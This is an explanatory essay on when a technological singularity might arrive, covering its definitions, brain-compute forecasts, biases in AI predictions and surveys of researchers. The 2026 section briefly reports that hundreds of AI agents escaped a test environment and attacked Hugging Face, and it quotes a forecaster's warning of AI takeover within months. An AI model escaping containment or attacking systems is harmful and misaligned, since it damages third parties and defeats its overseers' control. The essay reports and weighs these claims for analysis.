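# When a technological singularity might arrive, and whether matching the brain's computing power would explain the mind

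## What a singularity is, and what it means to match or to understand a brain

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress beyond what people can predict or control. Since the 1990s, many writers have tried to date it by estimating when computers will match the computing power of the human brain. Critics answer that building a computer as powerful as a brain would not explain how the mind works. Both sides may be right, because the question of when someone will build a mind is separate from whether anyone could then explain it.

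### Three senses of the word

The New Republic's *The Prophet* explains that in mathematics a singularity is the point where a model stops working, and in astrophysics it is the centre of a black hole. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to human history in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress at a faster pace. Later writers meant something more specific, though they did not all mean the same event.

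The oldest modern sense of "singularity" comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who called it an "intelligence explosion". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

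That conclusion assumes that each improvement leads to enough further improvements. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. For an explosion to occur, each improvement in intelligence has to set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is k, a single improvement leads to 1 + k + k² + k³ + … improvements in all. If k is 0.5, the total never passes 2, and if k is 0.9, it never passes 10. If k stays above 1, the total grows until some physical limit stops it. Good's definition does not specify k, so a machine could fit the definition and improve its successors a little without setting off an explosion.

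The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge defined the singularity by a limit on foresight. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes it as a point "where our models must be discarded". He thought novelists had noticed it first, because their most careful extrapolations kept ending in a future they could not describe. He named four ways of getting there: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. All four lead to superhuman intelligence, which Vinge called the essence of the matter. Yudkowsky illustrates the limit on foresight with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. A person would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move, though even a weak player can predict quite safely that it will win. Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the term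 "singularity", but Vinge credits von Neumann. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his own first use of it in print to January 1983, in the magazine *Omni*.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a merging of people and machines. He told Science Friday, an American radio programme, that it "basically means" being able to shift awareness between one's own brain and the cloud. Publishers Weekly's review of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quotes him as saying that brain–computer interfaces would do this by extending the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, with layers of virtual neurons. In his account, superhuman AI comes first, as a tool that helps people build the interfaces.

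People who agree on the facts can still date the singularity about fifteen years apart if they use the word in different senses. According to Penguin's summary of Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer*, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, become superintelligent during the 2030s, and connect directly to human brains by 2045. Kurzweil's singularity is the last of these events. Someone who accepted his whole forecast but used Vinge's sense would put the singularity at about 2030, or in the 2030s at the latest. So someone who expects the singularity in 2045 may expect superhuman machines sooner than someone who expects it in 2040.

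The senses also conflict over how to forecast. Yudkowsky places Kurzweil in a school that expects technology to follow smooth curves, and so expects to predict when it will cross important thresholds. But extending today's curve of chip performance to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both Vinge, who holds that nobody can forecast what happens after that arrival, and Good, who holds that progress would then become faster than the old curve predicts. A hardware trend is therefore evidence, at most, about when superhuman intelligence might arrive.

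### Operations per second and operations in total

The usual unit for comparing brains with computers is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a machine performs each second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives two reference points from that year. A V100 processor, which cost around $10,000, performed about 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) FLOP/s. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

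An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so Fugaku was between three and four orders of magnitude faster than the single processor. Forecasters use these units because computing power has grown by repeated doubling, and a factor of ten takes a little over three doublings. If speed doubles every eighteen months, each order of magnitude takes about five years. A tenfold error therefore shifts a forecast by only about five years, but larger errors can shift it by decades. Vinge reports that at a 1992 workshop, some participants put the largest computers within three orders of magnitude of the brain, while others suspected the gap was as wide as ten. With speed doubling every eighteen months, closing a gap of three orders of magnitude would take about fifteen years, and closing a gap of ten would take about fifty.

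Hardware parity is the point at which a computer performs as many useful operations per second as a human brain. Carlsmith makes this comparison without assuming that brains perform FLOPs. He asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does them, given the right software. His estimate assumes that the computer also has enough memory and moves data fast enough. Otherwise its arithmetic units would sit idle, and it could reach the brain's FLOP/s and still be unable to run a mind. A clever program might also need far fewer operations than he estimates, because the brain's way of doing a task may not be the most efficient one. Hardware parity is therefore neither a guarantee of human-level AI (AI that matches people across intellectual work) nor a strict requirement for it.

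FLOP/s is a rate, while training compute is the total number of operations it takes to train an AI model. The two differ as speed differs from distance. Engineers train a model by running it on a great many examples and adjusting it after its errors, rather than by writing out its behaviour rule by rule. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from the AI company DeepMind, trained on roughly five million games against itself. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. On a chip that sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, classifying a picture would take a ten-thousandth of a second and the training would take a little over a day.

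A computer that could run a human-level mind in real time might therefore be much too slow to train one within any useful period. But as Carlsmith points out, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. Extra hardware can therefore replace some of the knowledge needed to program a mind, though we cannot determine from a FLOP/s figure for the brain whether it can replace enough.

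### What would count as understanding

Understanding the mind here means having an explanation of how cognition works that accounts for why it behaves as it does and predicts what happens when conditions change. In *Vision* (1982), the British neuroscientist David Marr worked out what such an explanation has to contain for any device that processes information, starting with the example of a supermarket cash register.

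Marr called the top level the computational theory. It explains what a device computes and why it computes that rather than something else. A cash register, for example, adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Buying an item and returning it should leave the customer where she began. These are the rules of addition for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and Marr holds that they define the operation. That is slightly too strong, since a register that rolled over to zero at $100 would obey all four. But the example still shows that a computational theory argues from the demands of a task to the operation that meets them.

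The next level down, representation and algorithm, covers how the device represents numbers and what procedure it follows. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, XXXVII or, in binary, 100101. The choice matters because a reader can see at a glance whether a decimal numeral is a power of ten but not whether it is a power of two, and multiplying in Roman numerals is laborious. With decimal numerals, the register can add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds nine.

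The lowest level is the hardware, and the same procedure can run on different kinds. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the register's wires and transistors. Marr also describes a machine that never loses at noughts and crosses, which two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, so understanding one leaves much about the others unknown. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms, in 1976 and 1979, for stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the differing images in the two eyes. Experiments on human perception counted against the first as the brain's method and favoured the second, though both rested on the same theory of what the task required. The division into three levels is not fixed either, since Marr had counted four in a 1976 working paper, *From Computational Theory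 to Psychology and Neurophysiology*.

Marr thought the computational theory was the most important and most neglected of these levels. He compared scientists who hope to explain perception from neurons alone with someone who examines nothing but feathers to find out how birds fly. The shape of a feather makes sense to someone who knows aerodynamics. The cash register illustrates his point. An engineer with a perfect wiring diagram could trace the current through every part and work out what total the machine will display for any basket of goods, but she could not tell whether the total was wrong unless she knew that the machine is supposed to add.

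A FLOP/s figure is less informative than the wiring diagram. It measures how fast the hardware runs, but not what procedure it follows or what task it performs. For example, one computer may be forecasting the weather while another of equal speed runs a payroll.

### The chain behind brain-based dates

Forecasts that start from the brain's computing power share four steps:

1. The human brain performs N operations per second.
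2. Computers reach N in year Y.
3. A human-level mind in a machine follows soon after Y.
4. A singularity follows that.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out all four in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He put N between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speeds doubled every twelve to eighteen months, the best machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. For the software, he looked to neuroscience and made what he called "a wild guess" that in about fifteen years researchers would know the brain's basic principles well enough to imitate them. He expected superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, to come soon after human-level AI, because AIs would help to build better AIs.

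In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had outlined a case for expecting superintelligence by about 2033, but that, all things considered, he gave it less than a 50% chance of arriving by then.

The first two steps are arithmetic, but much of the argument depends on the words "soon after" in the third. Vinge was more cautious. He expected the software to take many false starts and much experiment, and inferred that self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. Carlsmith calls the need for software a basic objection to dating AI by hardware alone, and adds that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who made the best-known forecasts of this kind, both recognised it and offered further arguments. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, above Bostrom's lower figure, and Bostrom recorded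 that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. This is weak evidence against "soon after", because Blue Gene/L was the fastest machine in the world, Bostrom had allowed up to another decade before AI researchers would have that much power to work with, and his higher figure was still far off. It does count against anyone who took the lower figure for N and read "soon after" as "at once".

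Speed alone gives only limited support to the last step, from a human-level mind to a singularity. A human-level AI would think twice as fast on hardware twice as fast, and after a few doublings it would be what Bostrom calls a weak superintelligence. Vinge doubted that this was the interesting kind, and wondered whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach even one human insight in a thousand years of thought. A human mind is a better starting point because it can do AI research. But the result then depends on how much each round of research improves the next, which is the k of the chain reaction.

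### Building a mind and explaining one

Even if computers matched the brain's computing power, people might still be unable to build a mind, because they lacked the right software or the means to train it. Or they might build one but be unable to explain what it computes, why, and by what procedure.

Building a working system and explaining how it works are separate abilities, and each can exist without the other. A workshop that copied a cash register part for part would have a working register but no theory of addition. The equivalent for the mind is brain emulation, a computer model that copies a particular brain's structure closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Training can also produce a working system without a theory of what it does. Marr made a related complaint that AI researchers of his day had for too long accepted a working program as a theory of the task it performed. Often,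 he wrote, the only way to find out whether such a program could handle a new case was to run it. It is also possible to have a theory without a working program. Marr regarded Noam Chomsky's grammar as a computational theory of syntax because it specified how English sentences decompose. The computer scientist Terry Winograd had objected that nobody could make it run on a computer. Marr replied that finding an algorithm was a separate job from specifying the decomposition, and that both had to be done.

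Forecasters have disagreed about how much builders must first understand about the brain or human thought. Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require more understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. Yet he expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and its behaviour to be only "partly explicable" by the theory of the brain he was proposing. Bostrom thought less understanding would be enough. His fifteen-year estimate was for learning enough basic principles to use them in a computer, and he said explicitly that it was not an estimate of when the brain might be completely understood. Vinge suspected that using computers to improve on human beings would be easier than first "figuring out" what people are and then building machines to match.

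The critics' point affects the date only if builders must explain the mind before they can create one. In that case, a singularity that depends on AI has to wait for the explanation, however fast computers become. If builders can create a mind by training or copying, the singularity could come before anyone has explained the mind.

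## Predictions by individuals, from Vinge's thirty years to 2026

Vinge gave two versions of his prediction in the paper he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In the abstract, he wrote that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". In the body of the paper, he went further and expected superhuman intelligence to be created within that time.

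Vinge based the date "largely" on computer hardware, whose progress had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for several decades. Of his four routes to superhuman intelligence, all but the biological one depend heavily on better computers. But he does not calculate a date from the curve in the paper. The closest he comes is citing an estimate by Moravec, which most participants at the 1992 workshop accepted, that hardware parity was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032.

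The writer Charles Platt had privately pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. Someone who always promises AI in thirty years can never be proved wrong, because the date keeps moving. Vinge responded by giving specific years, writing, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The later date was seven years beyond the thirty he had just claimed.

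The window is hard to reconcile with Vinge's warning that difficult software could delay self-aware machines until computers were well beyond the brain's power. If hardware parity might come as late as 2032, and the software later still, an arrival after 2030 should not have surprised him much. He mentioned that AI could come early if a human-equivalent mind were run very slowly on weaker hardware, but he called that far-fetched. The window makes sense for someone who expects parity early in Moravec's range and the software fairly soon afterwards, but Vinge gave no argument for either expectation.

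### Scoring the prediction

The thirty years ended in March 2023. No machine was then more intelligent than people in any general sense, so the version of his prediction in the body of Vinge's paper was wrong. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who remembers the models of 2023 as unable to add four-digit numbers reliably.

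The version in the abstract is harder to score. If someone builds a superhuman AI in 2029 with chips and methods that already existed in 2023, a defender of Vinge could say that the means had arrived on time and that nobody had yet put them together. We can't rule this out today, but a forecast that can only be checked years after its deadline isn't very useful.

The window, however, stays open until the end of 2030. Vinge wrote in 1993 that chess programs already played better than almost all humans, and that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. Superhuman skill at one task or a perfect exam score therefore can't be enough to fulfil the prediction. A reasonable test is Good's, which requires something that far surpasses people at all intellectual activities, whichever of Vinge's four routes led to it.

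That would make Vinge's prediction of superhuman intelligence correct. A singularity also requires the new intelligence to be driving progress beyond what people can predict or control. Vinge expected this to follow quickly, but it could take longer. If superhuman AI arrived in 2030 and took five years to have much effect on research, he would have been right about superhuman intelligence, but the singularity would come later than he predicted.

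By November 2026, about five-sixths of the window had passed. That month, the American magazine Mother Jones described the leading AI models as superhuman at mathematics and at parts of theoretical physics. This is a far broader achievement than chess, but it does not cover all intellectual activities.

Vinge also described what people would see if no singularity were coming. Hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The world would have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". Hardware progress did not level off. The fastest supercomputer of 2020 was more than a thousand times as fast as that of 2005, a doubling roughly every seventeen months.

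His positive signs are less useful. He expected automation to reach increasingly high-level jobs and radical ideas to become commonplace faster, though he admitted that his impression of the second trend might come from his imagination fading with age. He also thought the decisive step would probably surprise even the researchers who took it, in which case we could conclude little from a lack of warning signs in 2029.

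Vinge still thought a singularity "in the next few decades" was the most likely outcome, according to the summary of his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (Vinge 2007). The phrase may be the summariser's. If it was Vinge's, he had gone back to the kind of date that Platt complained about, since a few decades from 2007 could easily run past 2030.

### Good's century and Kurzweil's two dates

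Good had been more definite, writing in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but a single miss doesn't show that his odds were wrong, because a person who is 60% sure of something should be mistaken four times in ten. The bigger problem is that he had little basis for his date. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) list a prediction Good made in 1962, along with an earlier manuscript by Armstrong himself, among those that rest simply on the predictor's feelings.

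In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that AI would match people by 2029 and that the singularity, by which he means a merger of people and AI, would come in 2045. He repeated both dates in 2024. Unlike Good, he has a method. According to Armstrong and Sotala, he treats biological evolution, technology and computing as examples of one accelerating process. He then uses Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, to estimate when that process will reach a singularity.

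Kurzweil's argument is weakest at its first step, which assumes that evolution and chip-making belong to the same process. If they don't, Moore's law is only a fact about chips. Armstrong and Sotala remark that the main evidence for Kurzweil's grand law is his own expertise. In a later study of five famous AI predictions, including Kurzweil's, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. That conclusion favours Kurzweil's method over Good's, but it doesn't show whether the assumptions in Kurzweil's model are right.

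Platt's complaint does not apply to Kurzweil's forecast, because its date has stayed fixed. In 2005 he predicted human-level AI by 2029, then twenty-four years away, and he repeated the date when it was five years away. He has also stated the forecast in a form that others can check: a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test a judge holds a written conversation with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A pass would confirm Kurzweil's first date but not Vinge's window, because a machine can pass for a person without being more intelligent than one.

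### Ninety-five dated predictions

Three forecasters are too few to show whether people are good at making these predictions. Armstrong and Sotala had a larger collection, compiled by Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of what was then the Singularity Institute. Wang and Potter searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI.

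To compare the predictions, Armstrong turned each into a single year. He used the midpoint if a predictor gave a range, and the named year if a predictor gave a year with a 50% chance. He didn't adjust the date if the prediction was about intelligence slightly below or above human level. Some of this required guesswork. Vinge's paper, for example, could give 2008 if "within thirty years" is read as a range and its midpoint is used, 2023 if it is read as a deadline, or 2017 if the midpoint of his window is used instead.

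The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Still, 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which Armstrong and Sotala called weak evidence that people prefer such dates. One explanation is that a date twenty years off is near enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too far off for a wrong prediction to embarrass him during his career.

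Forecasts that stay the same distance away also have a more innocent explanation. Suppose someone thinks that AI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. That person will always honestly give even odds of AI within twenty years, whether in 1970 or 2010. But the belief implies that nothing learned in those forty years changed the odds. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues more generally that such forecasts are some evidence that forecasters are not using what happens around them, but weaker evidence than they first seem.

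The study's best-known result, that experts and non-experts made the same predictions, came from a misread spreadsheet. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explained the mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on, say, a model or a philosophical argument, not whether the person making it was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison because they sometimes gave reasons and sometimes did not.

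When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the predictor's field, the groups no longer looked alike. Among researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who aim to build machines with the full range of human abilities, 54% predicted AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of this last group expected to wait more than 75 years. The groups were small, so the exact percentages mean little, but the predictions no longer support the claim that expertise makes no difference to the dates people give. They don't show whether the experts' dates are more accurate.

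Armstrong and Sotala also compared the whole collection with the 15 predictions that had already failed. The two looked similar, so they inferred that recent predictions probably suffer from the same faults as the failed ones. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, showed why this doesn't follow. Failed predictions are weighted towards short forecasts, because more of the long ones haven't had time to fail. If equal numbers of people in 1980, 1990 and 2000 had predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years, then by the end of 2010 all the predictions from 1980 would have failed, but only the ten-year predictions from 2000 would have. The failures would contain three ten-year predictions for every two twenty-year predictions and every one thirty-year prediction, even though people predicted in the same way each time.

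So the failed predictions are a poor guide to the rest. Armstrong and Sotala give better reasons to expect bad forecasts. People learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years has to wait twenty years to find out. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that comes from steady work, which people can forecast fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. Forecasts of AI based on computer speed assume that steady work will be enough, so they are sound only if the forecaster can show that no new idea is needed. Vinge could not show this, and his remark about false starts suggests he doubted it.

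Their example of a problem for which nobody could sensibly predict a solution date was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers. Mother Jones reported that in November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic claimed to have proved it with the help of Claude, the company's AI model.

### Does AI arrive just before the forecaster dies?

A popular theory explains the dates by the predictors' ages. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and compared them with the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched for every predictor. Maes did not keep her data. In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), the writer Kevin Kelly turned her observation into a law, which he named after her and the journalist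 Joel Garreau. It states that most favourable predictions about technology give dates within the predictor's lifetime.

Kelly's own evidence for it was thin. In the predictions he gathered, about half the predictors, rather than most, expected the singularity before they died, even assuming they would all live to be 100, which few people do.

Armstrong and Sotala tested a narrower version, that people expect AI at the very end of their lives. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the dates, or 22%, fell within five years of it. This does not quite refute Kelly, since a thirty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years fits his law without expecting it at the end of life. But if people were fitting AI into the time they had left, older predictors should give nearer dates. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same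 collection with 65 predictions, gives a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted waiting time, which is practically zero. The hope of being rescued from death may influence some individuals, but it doesn't explain the pattern of dates.

### Who chooses to predict

A better explanation for early dates is that people who expect AI soon have more reason to say so. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes several ways this happens. Someone who thinks AI is ten years away has an urgent message and an interesting book to write, while someone who thinks it is a century away usually writes about something else. If ten people write books about the year 2050 and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a reader who collects predictions will find only the early ones.

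A collection of predictions can record only one side of a disagreement. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet against Kurzweil's claim about the Turing test, and the original collection counted the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor.

AI Impacts estimated the size of this effect by comparing predictions people volunteered in public with those they gave when surveyed. The surveys gave somewhat later dates, and AI Impacts put the difference at less than a decade.

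Career choice may matter more. People who think human-level AI is achievable soon are more likely to work on it, and journalists and conference organisers then ask them for dates as experts. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* concludes that public predictions are probably too early by "roughly decades". This is the less certain of the two estimates, because the gap between the groups doesn't show which is mistaken. AGI researchers might expect AI sooner because they know more about it.

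### Declarations and warnings in 2026

In 2026 some of the best-known people in the AI industry went from predicting a singularity to saying that it had begun. Elon Musk, who runs the company xAI, said so in early January (Twyman, 2026, *The Experts Are Divided*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in the summer that the singularity had arrived. Van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, asked two South African experts about Altman's claim. They agreed on how to test it but disagreed about whether it met the test.

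Neither man appears to have explained what he meant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, made this his main complaint in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, where he went through the usual senses of the word and argued that none fitted. People have not merged with machines, so it isn't Kurzweil's singularity. They can still look some way into the future, so it isn't a limit on foresight. No machine far surpasses every human at everything, so it isn't Good's. And progress has not escaped human control, because people could still switch the systems off.

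The last of these is the most open to dispute. *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay from October 2026, points to an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an isolated test environment and together attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Marcus replies that a person at OpenAI had started the test, and that the company's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack. Even on the more alarming account, people lost control of some programs for a time, which is far short of losing control of the direction of technology as a whole, as a singularity would require.

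Marcus also thinks that chief executives of AI companies make such claims because it is part of the job. Investors pay more for a company they believe is about to change history, so the executives would probably make the claims whether or not they were true. Marcus traces similar talk from Musk back to 2017, which is a reason to read little into his repeating it in 2026. People now use the word "singularity" so loosely that it can mean almost anything. Twyman, a layman, treated it as a personal event and chose 22 February 2026 as the date of his own by intuition.

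On 5 November 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Several prominent forecasters then moved their predicted dates earlier, including Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027.

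Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a world in which, within six months, there is "a disaster that kills very large numbers of people" or someone has overthrown the government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, summarises Christiano's view as a possible takeover by AI within six to twelve months. A takeover by AI would meet the part of the definition of a singularity about human control, though Christiano did not use that term. He was describing a risk, so he will not be proved wrong if June 2027 passes without such an event.

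Patel, according to the same summary, now expects superintelligence by 2030. If he is right, it will arrive just before Vinge's window closes. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI recently went from hopeless to brilliant. He thinks both fields contain many fairly easy discoveries that someone with enormous persistence could make. In September, the technologist Ramez Naam had argued against an imminent intelligence explosion. He pointed to OpenAI's own data, which showed AI automating only short pieces of the research process, and he expected each further gain to require much more computing power and money than the last. The two disagree mainly about how many easy discoveries remain, which neither can count.

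These forecasts are about different events, so a date means little unless we know which event it refers to. Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean by the time left, including the time until an AI has a particular ability, until people can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone dies. He estimates that the chance of AI able to take over AI research entirely arriving in 2027 is somewhat less than half. Someone could agree with that estimate and still expect a singularity much later if they thought AI research would soon run short of computing power or good ideas.

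Most of the November warnings were also reactions to one report, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Anthropic had removed the most important data from the report's public version. Ajeya Cotra, another of the alarmed forecasters, works at METR and is married to Christiano. Mother Jones acknowledged that it had quoted some of the most alarmed people in the field. A few days after the METR report, OpenAI published richer data on its own work and found only a small increase in the rate of progress.

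AI Impacts' corrections don't easily fix this. They were based on forecasts that mostly looked decades ahead, and adding twenty years to a forecast for 2027 would just replace one guess with another. Changes of mind deserve more attention. Kurzweil has expected human-level AI in 2029 for more than twenty years, so we learn nothing new about AI when he repeats the forecast. When someone who used to expect a long wait begins to expect a short one, something has usually persuaded them, and it is better to examine that directly than to count the people it has persuaded.

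## Surveys of researchers, forecasters and the public

People who volunteer predictions tend to expect AI soon. Surveys partly correct for this because the organisers choose whom to ask and can include people who would never have volunteered a prediction. One survey also produced a second thirty-year figure, which is easy to confuse with Vinge's.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013. The recipients belonged to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. They received 170 replies, a response rate of 31%.

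The questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. They then estimated how likely AI was to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of such a machine existing, and within thirty. The medians were 10% and 75%.

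The thirty years begin when human-level AI arrives. Counting them from the survey gives 2043, a date the respondents never gave. Someone who accepted both median answers would see a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within thirty years after that. Multiplying the two gives at least about a 38% chance of superintelligence by 2070. The total would be somewhat higher because human-level AI could also arrive after 2040 and still lead to superintelligence by 2070.

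The sample leaned towards people who expected AI early. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 replies came from the AGI conferences and only 29 from the most-cited authors. The AGI group gave a 90% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI, while the most-cited authors gave 50%. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted the conferences that supplied most of the replies, so many of the respondents knew who was asking.

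### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has since put nearly the same questions to authors at leading AI conferences four times. It also uses the term "high-level machine intelligence", but defines it much more strictly, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells respondents to consider whether this is feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts it.

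| Year of survey | Researchers counted | Even chance of "every task" | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 21% of the 1,634 authors contacted from two conferences responded to the 2016 round. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* estimated a wait of 37 years, until 2059, which a later recalculation changed to 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 round, which widened the survey to six publication venues and drew responses from 15% of the people contacted. The fourth round went out in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*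 (2026) that 10% of 19,874 invitations received a reply and that the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

Over eight years, the date these researchers predicted for AI moved nineteen years earlier, with nearly all of the shift coming after 2022. Grace and colleagues note that ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched in the year before their 2023 survey. The respondents seem to have revised their forecasts in response to events, which is better than always predicting that AI is the same number of years away, but it doesn't show that the new dates are right.

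Each round reached a largely different set of people, which makes small movements hard to interpret. In a separate survey in late 2019, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2060, about the same as in 2016. The organisers also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016, and that group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. Nobody has published a similar comparison of the same people's answers for the much larger movement after 2022.

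Grace and colleagues show from earlier research that such low response rates are normal for surveys of this size, but people who reply may still differ from people who don't. Surveying conference authors probably makes the dates too late, because it misses many researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to and work with the strongest systems before anyone else does.

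### When all tasks come before all jobs

In 2023 AI Impacts asked one randomly chosen part of its sample when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked another part the same question about every occupation. The answers gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The gap was still 56 years in the fourth survey, with 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

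Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and thinking about particular jobs may have brought difficulties to mind. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations", or estimated when employers would actually replace their staff.

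The answers also depend on a smaller change of wording. Half the sample named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, while the other half gave the chance for a stated year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers for all tasks. The median respondent in the first group put the 50% mark twenty years away, while the median respondent in the second gave a 30% chance within twenty years and 50% within forty. Nobody knows which question produces better forecasts, so AI Impacts weights both equally.

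Changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved the date by 69 years, while developments in AI between 2016 and 2024 moved it by 19. This is a strong reason to distrust any single date from the series. The trend is more trustworthy because the wording stayed almost the same between rounds.

### How many answers become one year

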